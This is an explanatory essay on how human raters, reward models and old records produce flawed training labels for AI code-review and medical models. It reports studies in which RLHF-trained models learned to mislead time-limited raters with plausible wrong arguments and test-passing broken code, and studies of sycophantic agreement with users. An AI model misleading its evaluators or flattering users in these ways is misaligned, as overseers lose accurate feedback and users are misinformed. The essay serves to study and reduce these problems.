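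### How long raters have

Raters produce many more labels with a three-minute limit than with a thirty-minute one, and three minutes is plenty to check the complaint about `tmp`. It is probably too little to work out how two withdrawals can interleave, and writing a test takes even longer. Short limits therefore do the most damage to the kinds of findings that are slow to verify. When raters run out of time, they have to judge the output by how it looks, including how confident it sounds.

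*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people under a time limit judged a model's outputs before and after training. One task used QuALITY, which has reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had supplied the reference label. The other task used APPS, which has programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test.

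The researchers hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For judging a program, they earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

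These raters didn't supply the training rewards. For the questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from earlier human judgements of arguments about such passages, and another with a reward model built from votes on Arena. They had no large set of human judgements for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. They based this on a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

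Training barely improved correctness, but raters approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs. They also became worse at spotting wrong ones.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
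| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the rise in approval. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because the people judging answers used the full three minutes for both models, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the rise didn't come from a few gullible people.

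The trained models had become better at passing the checks that people had time to do. On the questions, the starting model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence, whereas the trained model gave consistent arguments and invented evidence that sounded relevant. On the programs, the trained model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the raters' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

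These results suggest that raters' detection rate can fall as the model is trained. They recognised 70% of the wrong programs before training but only 52% afterwards. An auditor who measures raters on the starting model's outputs may therefore overestimate how well they will do later. Everyone judging the same task had the same time limit, so the study doesn't show how much more time would have helped. It may well have helped on the questions, because a 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes an ordinary reader about fifteen minutes, so the raters could only skim for the relevant lines.

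### The re-examination of the time-pressure study

Later work cast doubt on how well this experiment represents ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, read the published code and reran part of the training. They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story. Neither could check an argument against the text, so both could reward an argument for sounding right.

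In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, because it had so little of the story that it could do not much better than guess and then argue well.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setting that used Arena votes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Llama 2 could not read such long texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts, for example to have the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. Training no longer raised the reward by sacrificing correctness.

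They blame the missing text entirely for the original reward hacking, but their control run doesn't support this. When they cut the stories again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The new model or the new prompts may have been enough to stop it. The control run does show that the story made a large difference to accuracy, since nothing else changed between the two runs. But it can't show how much of that difference came from the reward, because both the policy and the reward model lost the story.

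Chandna and colleagues also left much of the original study untested. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether timed raters would find the repaired model's wrong answers more convincing. They didn't retrain the model whose reward came from judgements of arguments, though its reward model had the same defect. They found that the software for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't retrain that model either, and say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

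The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They said they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so, and that the reward models differed enough from real people that success in fooling people was still unintended. They added that common training software also cuts long texts, and that a reward model without the story represents people who have no time to check a long source. The point about intention is fair, but the comparison with hurried people is weaker, because a person with three minutes and a searchable passage can check a quotation and a reward model without the passage cannot. The original paper also called its setup standard and, according to the re-examination, never mentioned the missing text.

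The measurements of human raters are still valid. People with the passage in front of them approved about 70% of the wrong answers from a model trained on Arena votes, and experienced Python programmers approved nearly half of the wrong programs. But the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result by default no longer holds. The question-answering experiments are better evidence about rewards that don't depend on the source text, which is close to the problem Lang and colleagues describe. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that production systems trained on user feedback have already shown it.

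### How much raters know

General raters are cheap and easy to find, and they may resemble the people who will read the output. They are a sensible choice for judging whether a review is clear. Specialists cost more and are harder to book, so the case for hiring them depends on whether they notice errors that others miss. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide less direct evidence that they do than one might expect.

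*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked ten laypeople and five physicians to rate three chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople rated everything favourably and hardly distinguished between the chatbots. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored those answers as more accurate and complete. They trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. If raters preferred whatever was easiest to understand, their labels for ChatGPT's answers could therefore lower the reward for accuracy. The groups were small, though, and the study flagged very few hallucinations, so it can't show which errors laypeople overlook.

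Experts sometimes give higher ratings than less specialised raters. In *When AI speaks like a specialist* (2025), inflammatory bowel disease specialists and other clinicians rated the same answers, some written by ChatGPT and some by people. The specialists gave an average of 4.32 out of 5 and the others 3.95, with a similar difference for accuracy alone (4.44 against 3.96). The specialists may have recognised correct statements that the other clinicians hesitated to accept because they were unfamiliar, as general raters do with warnings about race conditions. But the ratings don't show who was right, and the specialists may simply have been generous.

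Raters can also react to who seems to have written an answer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to questions about medicines. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the physicians'. Beginner, advanced and expert evaluators all identified at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers as written by AI, so opinions about AI could have influenced the ratings at every level of expertise. This matters less in RLHF, where a model has usually written both outputs.

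Evidence about specific kinds of error comes mainly from experiments that compare physicians with AI judges. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians and two versions of an AI judge checked the same 100 draft replies to patients. The physicians flagged 54 clinical reasoning errors, while the AI judges flagged 43 and 36. The physicians were also much more likely to object to a recommendation that broke the clinic's workflow. They flagged only 16 communication and readability problems, while the AI judges flagged 37 and 32. The AI judges put relatively more weight on wording, much like the raters who reward the complaint about `tmp`, although the counts alone don't show whose flags were correct.

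*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) found a similar pattern in clinical notes. Physicians consistently flagged subtle contradictions of cause and effect that models often overlooked, such as a treatment recommendation that didn't fit earlier measurements of the patient's circulation. The models did well on familiar patterns, such as classic findings on medical images. The smaller model o1-mini missed the circulation error, but GPT-4.1 caught it after seeing relevant examples, and current models may catch more of these errors.

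In both experiments, physicians had the clearest advantage on errors that appear only when someone connects several facts that look fine separately. A race condition is this kind of error, so it seems reasonable to expect specialist programmers to have a similar advantage over general raters, but neither experiment included lay raters or code. The advantage may also be limited, since the programming students in the study by Wen and colleagues knew Python well and still approved many wrong programs.

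Experts also disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject-matter experts, trained coders, crowd workers and language models on the same 20 texts. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the ten texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on the ten where the models agreed least. Agreement within the other groups fell in much the same way. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had three experts use the same criteria and scale as crowd workers. The experts disagreed often enough that the paper advises against treating expert labels as ground truth. Both studies involve judgements that no test can settle, but a developer can settle many disagreements about the withdrawal function by running it, which is usually a better use of money than asking a third expert.

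### Where to spend the money

Developers can assign different pairs to different raters. Suppose they have 10,000 preference pairs, and in 100 of them exactly one review reports a real race condition. An ordinary label costs $1.30, following the estimate by Banerjee and colleagues, and a specialist's label costs $9, the most that Wen and colleagues paid for a ten-minute judgement. If ordinary raters label everything, the bill is $13,000 and the reward gap for race conditions is −0.32. If specialists with a detection rate of 0.9 label everything, the bill is $90,000 and the gap is +1.66. If those specialists label only the 100 race-condition pairs and ordinary raters label the rest, the gap is still +1.66 and the bill is $13,770.

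Developers first have to find those pairs. They can search the reviews for words such as "lock" or "at the same time". The search will also return false alarms, which specialists should judge anyway so that the model doesn't learn to report race conditions that don't exist. If the search returns 500 pairs, the bill rises to $16,850, about 30% more than with ordinary raters alone. Real specialists may cost much more than $9 a label. At $50, the same 500 pairs would bring the total to $37,350, so developers might send only some of them to specialists. To make the gap positive, they would need to send about a fifth of the race-condition pairs from every kind of program.

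A search works here because at least one review mentions the bug. Pairs where both reviews omit it are much harder to find, and AI judges may not help much. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges could pick out incomplete medical answers for clinicians to review. The judges did no better than chance or only slightly better. Clinicians would still have had to review the vast majority of the dataset to catch 90% of the incomplete answers.

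Disagreement between models is another possible signal, since *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that it identified texts that experts also disagreed on. It would probably miss any type of finding that all the models overlook, because the models would agree on the wrong answer.

Developers can run a small pilot before deciding how many specialists to hire. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a method for projects that can afford only one expert. The expert labels a subset of the items, and the developer checks whether a language model or non-expert raters come closer to those labels. For the code-review model, the developer should run this comparison separately for race conditions and naming complaints, because an overall figure could hide poor agreement on the rarer class. The pilot should also vary the evidence raters see and the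 time they have. If general raters recognise the race condition once they see a failing test, the developer can pay for the test environment instead of the specialists.

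## Choosing the question so that style and false alarms do not win

More evidence and more time help raters recognise a race condition, but the label also depends on which question they answer. When raters choose the better of two outputs overall, features that everyone notices count for more than features that few people notice. Suppose every rater would take five points off a review for overlooking the race condition and one point for sounding hesitant. All of them notice the hesitation but only 20% recognise the race condition, so the average deduction is one point for either flaw. Although the raters consider overlooking the bug five times as bad, a reward model trained on their labels learns to penalise both flaws equally.

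Tone can also affect whether raters think there is an error, because a rater who assumes that confident reviewers are usually right may not check. Asking about errors separately stops a good tone from making up for a bug the rater has noticed, but it doesn't help if the tone has already convinced the rater that the reviewer is right.

### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found evidence of both problems. One group of crowdworkers marked outputs for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, false statements and refusals of reasonable requests. A separate group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from four language models and from the datasets' reference texts.

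The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten had a measurable effect, and refusals had the largest. Factual errors had a much smaller effect, as did inconsistencies, in which an output misrepresents information from the request. The other four kinds were the rarest, so the experiment can't show whether raters ignore them.

The raters may still have cared about facts. Factual errors are harder to find than refusals, and the crowdworkers who marked errors agreed much less about them (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Less reliable marks would by themselves make factual errors appear to matter less.

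### How a confident tone hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write authoritatively and persuasively, cautiously and uncertainly, in simple words, or in complex technical language. Crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 outputs without seeing these instructions. The researchers checked 300 outputs for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

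| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

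By the researchers' count, authoritative outputs contained factual errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported errors in the authoritative outputs less than a third as often. Even if every report was correct, the crowdworkers caught only about 57% of the factual errors in cautious outputs and 9% in authoritative ones. The worked example's break-even detection rate of one third lies between these figures, so a change of tone alone could turn the reward gap for a class of findings from positive to negative.

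Complex language had less effect on the reporting of factual errors, but it seemed to hide repetition. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex outputs, while the crowdworkers found it in 3.2%.

The researchers told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs they checked, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Time pressure may therefore explain part of the low detection rate. The researchers knew what they were testing when they made their own checks, which they acknowledge weren't strictly unbiased. With 300 outputs spread over five conditions, each of their percentages is based on about 60 outputs, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is uncertain. The difference between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is much harder to explain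 by chance.

Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in other ways too.

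### Style features in reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested five features that a reward model might mistake for quality: length, list formatting, technical jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen that feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites because rewriting would have introduced other differences from the original answer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority's choice served as the standard.

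The researchers measured skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and the miscalibration rate, the share in which the model's choice conflicts with the human majority. High skew isn't necessarily a fault, because people may like the feature too. For example, reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it almost as often, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of pairs.

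Across all five features, four open reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. They scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

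The reward models' training data leaned the same way for some features. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, raters preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. If jargon alone caused that 54.4% preference, it would multiply the odds of jargon almost sixfold under the odds rule at β = 0.1.

However, the people who judged the controlled pairs leaned slightly against the five features. The average correlation between a feature and the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. One explanation for the difference is that jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies real technical content, and raters chose those answers for the content. A reward model could then learn to favor the jargon itself, even from labels that contain no mistakes. The evidence for this is only correlational, because the researchers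 didn't train a reward model from scratch on data without the imbalance.

They tried to correct the existing models with 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature in which only the rejected answer had the feature, in some cases adding a few hundred ordinary examples. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in the RewardBench score. The improvement was clear only for vagueness, where conflict fell by 22.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0), and for jargon, where it fell by 17.0 points (2.9 to 31.1). Conflict may have risen slightly for lists and agreement. The method covers only features that somebody thought to test, and repairing a bias in one feature can move it to another.

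### Agreement with the user

Suppose a programmer writes "I've already checked this for timing problems" above a change that contains a race condition. A review that accepts this claim is more pleasant to read than one that contradicts the programmer by reporting the race condition. Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistake.

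In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters preferred answers that agreed with the user, using 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others stayed the same. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

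They then used 266 misconceptions to test cases where agreeing with the user meant endorsing something false. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but the agreeing answer still won for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. A bug report that explains how two withdrawals can overlap is therefore likely to do better than one that only says the code is unsafe.

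Later evidence on whether people prefer sycophantic answers is mixed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that some user studies have found that people trust and prefer such answers even when the answers affect their judgements. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices, and much of it was appropriate. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

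In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a five-country dataset designed to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three.

The averages combine kinds of claim with very different margins. For valid factual claims, where agreement is correct, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly the other way. A developer who trained on the Arena votes might therefore need to correct a bias that is largely absent from Community Alignment. Even when raters are right to prefer agreement, a reward model may learn to score agreement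 highly in general.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to differences in the raters' tasks. Arena's voters may have picked the answer they personally liked, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to imagine they had written the request, and Community Alignment's raters may have paid more attention to values. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their raters and prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the question.

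### How wording and context change the recorded preference

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of a question changes people's choices. Participants learned how many points each object on a small map was worth, then compared two paths of a delivery vehicle. People can judge a path by the points it collected or by how close its moves came to the best possible ones, and these standards sometimes favour different paths. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with wording meant to encourage one of the standards. Choices moved towards the intended standard, but the change was statistically significant only for some standards and settings.

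Teaching people a standard, with practice and feedback, had a clearer effect within the same game. When they moved to a different game, only the simpler standard, counting points, carried over, perhaps because the harder one had tired them. A developer who trains raters to find race conditions in banking code should therefore check that the raters also find them in other programs. The experiment used paths in a game, so it doesn't show how much a new question would change the ratings of code reviews.

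The word "helpful" is particularly open to interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal that they are judging different things. They also cite older psychological experiments in which people chose one option but gave the rejected option a higher numerical rating. Asking raters to score two outputs instead of choosing between them can therefore change the label, even if the raters and outputs stay the same.

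Wording affects reward models as well. Claude 2's reward model favoured answers that were less sycophantic when Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation.

### Forms of rating question

An overall preference captures qualities that the developers forgot to list, such as a condescending tone. The first experiment by Hosking and colleagues supports this use, since several quite different kinds of error affected the overall score. But an overall preference offers little protection against misses and red herrings, because a rater can let a pleasant style make up for a missed bug and leave no record of it.

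Separate scores for correctness, completeness and false claims prevent that exchange. A review that leaves out the race condition loses points for completeness, and one that invents bugs loses points for false claims. Developers need both scores because the easiest way to miss fewer bugs is to report more bugs, whether or not they are real. This follows Coyne's recommendation to split up rating tasks, but direct evidence for it is limited.

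Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers couldn't score each quality of an output fully independently of the others. Some of the outputs they rated had been written by the same model for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though the mismatch affected neither. A poor first impression probably influenced their other answers.

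Crowdworkers who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that matched the reported errors more closely than did the scores of people who hadn't seen the error list. The researchers take this as evidence that checking for errors primed the scores. However, the first group supplied both the error marks and the scores, so some of the closer match may have come from individual raters being harsh or lenient throughout. The result gives developers a reason to put the error questions first, but it doesn't show that the later overall choice is more accurate.

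Requiring raters to write a reason can prevent careless clicks and help an auditor tell whether a rater disagreed about priorities or missed something. But a convincing reason is weak evidence of why the rater made the choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI answers. For four of each person's 20 pairs, the next page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked for a reason. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

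When participants didn't notice a swap, the reasons they gave were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so an auditor couldn't pick them out by either measure. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, and participants might have noticed more swaps if both answers had stayed on the screen. Wu suggests making raters state their criteria before they choose, but didn't test this. It seems safer to ask for a reason that someone else can check. A programmer can test "Two withdrawals of $80 from an account with $100 can leave −$60", but not "more thorough".

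The raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had to justify their choices and could declare a tie, and they leaned slightly against the style features. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that rated without justifications or ties.

A "cannot judge" option prevents guesses from becoming labels. Ghafouri and colleagues report that answers to opinion surveys change dramatically when respondents can say "I don't know", though that evidence comes from survey research, not ratings of model outputs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered a "can't tell" answer and excluded those labels, but didn't test the effect of doing so.

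In the worked example, at a detection rate of 0.2, 80 of every 100 raters don't recognise the race condition, and 70% of these choose the review that omits it. The reward gap would become positive if more than 40 of the 80 answered "cannot judge" and the rest still split 70 to 30. The option wouldn't help with raters who feel sure that the warning is a false alarm, because they think they can judge it. When other raters use it, the developer also learns which pairs to send to specialists.

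A single form can combine several of these features. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators judged 48 interactions on three separate criteria, pointed to evidence, gave a short reason, and could choose "indeterminate" as their final verdict. They agreed on 86.1% of the final verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the three annotators were among the researchers, and nobody rated the same items with a simpler form, so the pilot shows only that such a form is workable.

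### Two questions about the same pair of reviews

Review A reports the race condition, and review B complains about the name `tmp` instead. One hundred raters with a detection rate of 0.2 answer "Which review is more helpful?" Another hundred answer "Which real defects does each review miss?" and are told that a defect must make the program do something wrong. The developer turns each list into a preference for the review that misses fewer defects. Suppose everyone who recognises the race condition lists it as missing from B, and ten of the other raters ignore the instructions and list `tmp` as missing from A.

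| Raters | "Which review is more helpful?" | "Which real defects does each review miss?" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 who recognise the race condition | 18 choose A, 2 choose B | 20 labels for A |
| 80 who don't | 24 choose A, 56 choose B | 10 labels for B, 70 with no difference |
| Total | 42 for A, 58 for B | 20 for A, 10 for B, 70 with no difference |
| Reward gap for the race condition | −0.32 | +0.69 |

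The second gap leaves out the 70 raters who recorded no difference. If the developer counts each of them as half a vote for each review, the gap is +0.20, which is smaller but still positive. With the second question, the two raters who recognised the bug but preferred B for other reasons also give the right label. But the question doesn't make anyone better at finding race conditions. If more than 20 of the other raters had listed `tmp`, the gap would have been negative again.

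The larger benefit is that a developer can check what raters have named. If five independent raters each have a 20% chance of naming the race condition, at least one will name it 67% of the time. A programmer can then run the simultaneous withdrawals. If the balance goes negative, the bug is confirmed and the label can be set accordingly, whatever the other raters wrote. By comparison, when five raters vote on which review is more helpful, the majority favours A only about 35% of the time.

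Checking matters just as much when the warning is false. Suppose a lock in another file already prevents the withdrawals from overlapping, but 30 of the 100 raters believe review A and list the race condition as missing from B, while ten list `tmp` as before. Without a check, 75% of the labels that show a difference favor A, and the reward model learns to score a false alarm highly. The developer also needs to ask "Which claims in each review are false?" and have a specialist settle the disputes that a test can't.

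## Using old reports and user votes as labels

Developers have to pay raters to list the defects in a review, so they also reuse judgements that people made for other purposes. Hospitals keep years of X-ray reports, and companies that sell code-review products can see which comments their customers voted down. These labels are nearly free, but each source has its own systematic error. Radiologists leave out findings that are irrelevant to the doctor's question, so a developer who treats every unmentioned finding as absent will count a true report of one as a false alarm. Customers vote down comments that annoy them, including accurate bug reports, which will be labelled wrong if the developer treats every downvote as a correction.

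### What old reports leave out

A radiologist checking the position of a tube on an intensive-care X-ray may not mention that the heart is slightly enlarged. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) use the term "omission noise" for visible findings that are left out of a report because of workflow and priorities rather than the radiologist's uncertainty.

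The researchers measured omissions in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists reread a sample of the X-rays, and a finding counted as present if either judged it definitely or probably present. A separate test set of 500 X-rays has labels from a majority vote of five radiologists, which allows a second count of omissions.

| Finding | Missing from the report, two-radiologist review | Missing from the report, five-radiologist test set |
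|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 16 of 142 (11%) | 20 of 104 (19%) |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 21 of 55 (38%) | 80 of 153 (52%) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14 of 32 (44%) | 102 of 151 (68%) |

The two-radiologist count may include some false findings that only one person saw. Such errors can't explain the higher rates in the other column, where a majority had to agree on each finding. In both columns, reports omit effusions least often and enlarged hearts most often, so a model trained on these reports will receive much worse labels for enlarged hearts than for effusions.

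### How a perfect model comes to look wrong

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a finding, but only 60 of those patients' records mention it. A perfect model reports all 100 cases. A developer who scores it against the records will count 40 of those reports as false alarms. A worse model that reports only the 60 recorded cases will get a perfect score.

The same records can distort a reward. Let c be the share of true findings that the records mention, and let s be the probability that a patient has the finding, judging from the X-ray. If the developer always prefers the output that agrees with the record, the output with the finding wins with probability c × s. Its reward gap is positive only when this exceeds one half, which means

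s > 1 / (2c)

If the records mention every true finding (c = 1), the model gains by reporting any finding that is more likely present than absent. If they mention only 60% of true findings (c = 0.6), it gains only when the probability is above 83%, so it learns to leave out the subtle ones. If they mention fewer than half, it loses by reporting even obvious findings.

Old code reviews could do more damage than the raters in the worked example. If past reviewers mentioned only 20% of race conditions, a review that correctly reports one would win 20% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of −1.39. The gap was only −0.32 when raters recognised 20% of race conditions, because some raters who missed the bug still chose the review that reported it, whereas an old review that omits the bug always counts against a review that reports it.

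Kobayashi and colleagues found signs of this loss when they trained three medical models to imitate old reports from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection from a Boston hospital. The detection rate for the three findings fell in all six combinations of model and collection. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, it fell from 82% to 66% on CheXpert and from 83% to 63% on MIMIC-CXR. The wording of MedGemma's reports moved closer to the radiologists' on both collections, so a developer who measured only similarity would have seen an improvement. These detection rates cover findings that the original reports stated explicitly, so the models got worse even at findings the radiologists had mentioned. The researchers blame the omissions in the old reports, but they had no complete set of reports to train on for comparison.

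A reward that compares each output with the old report has the same weakness. The researchers tried one that combines similarity in wording with agreement about findings, and the results were inconsistent. MedGemma's F1 score for atelectasis, which is high only if the model finds most true cases and raises few false alarms, rose from 0.68 to 0.70 on CheXpert but fell from 0.73 to 0.65 on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers scored a fixed set of outputs to save computing time, which may have made this kind of training look worse than it is.

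### Treating an unmentioned finding as unknown

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a model from examples known to be positive and others whose status is unknown. A finding that a report mentions counts as present, and one it doesn't mention counts as unlabelled. Kobayashi and colleagues combined this idea with direct preference optimization to create PU-DPO.

Their method needs pairs of reports that differ in a single finding. The medical model writes a report, and a second language model corrects the report's treatment of the finding to match the original record. The second model then produces one version that mentions the finding and one that leaves it out. Because the rest of the text stays the same, the trained model is unlikely to learn a preference for style instead. A radiologist checked 70 pairs and, of the 69 that received an answer, judged 67 usable. However, where the record mentioned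 the finding, the preferred version was clinically correct in only 14 of 20 cases. The radiologist attributed the errors mostly to records that sounded more certain than the image justified, so old reports can overstate findings as well as omit them.

Ordinary DPO would prefer the version without the finding whenever the record doesn't mention it. PU-DPO minimises a corrected loss for each finding:

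loss = α × M − α × O + A

Here α is the share of all patients who have the finding, whether or not anyone reported it. M is the average loss on the reported cases when mentioning the finding counts as the right answer, and O is the average loss on the same cases when omitting it counts as right. A is the average loss on all patients when omitting it counts as right.

Suppose 50 of 100 patients have an effusion and the records mention 30 of them. The term A gives every patient one vote for omission, including the 20 whose effusion nobody reported. Subtracting α × O removes 50 omission votes from the 30 reported cases, which had only 30, so they end up with −20. On average, this cancels the 20 wrong votes from the unreported cases. Adding α × M gives the reported cases 50 votes for mentioning the effusion. The total is 50 votes for mentioning it and 50 for omitting it, as it would be with complete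 records.

The cancellation works only if the developer knows α and the reported cases look like the unreported ones. The second condition, known as "selected completely at random", means that every true case has the same chance of being mentioned. To estimate α without new labels, the researchers trained a classifier to separate reported cases from the rest and looked at the X-rays it scored highest. If 50% of reported cases and 10% of unlabelled X-rays score above some threshold, at most about 20% of the unlabelled patients have the finding. The estimate is exact when nobody without the finding scores above the threshold.

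### How well the correction works for each disease

Kobayashi and colleagues first tested the method on X-rays in which a finding was confirmed to be present or absent, in equal numbers. They deleted the mention of the finding from 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive reports at random. They then trained MedGemma and measured its detection rate on 5,000 other X-rays for each disease.

| Mentions deleted | Effusion, ordinary DPO | Effusion, PU-DPO | Cardiomegaly, ordinary DPO | Cardiomegaly, PU-DPO |
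|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 76% | 77% | 80% |
| 10% | 73% | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| 20% | 69% | 76% | 75% | 81% |
| 30% | 73% | 76% | 68% | 78% |

PU-DPO's detection rate hardly changed, while ordinary DPO's rate for cardiomegaly fell by nine percentage points. The paper describes a steady decline for ordinary DPO, but that method's detection rate for effusions rose back to 73% at the highest level of deletion. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. A general method for training on noisy preferences did worse on effusions. Its detection rate fell from 76% to 63% because it had no information about how many findings were missing or in which direction the labels were wrong.

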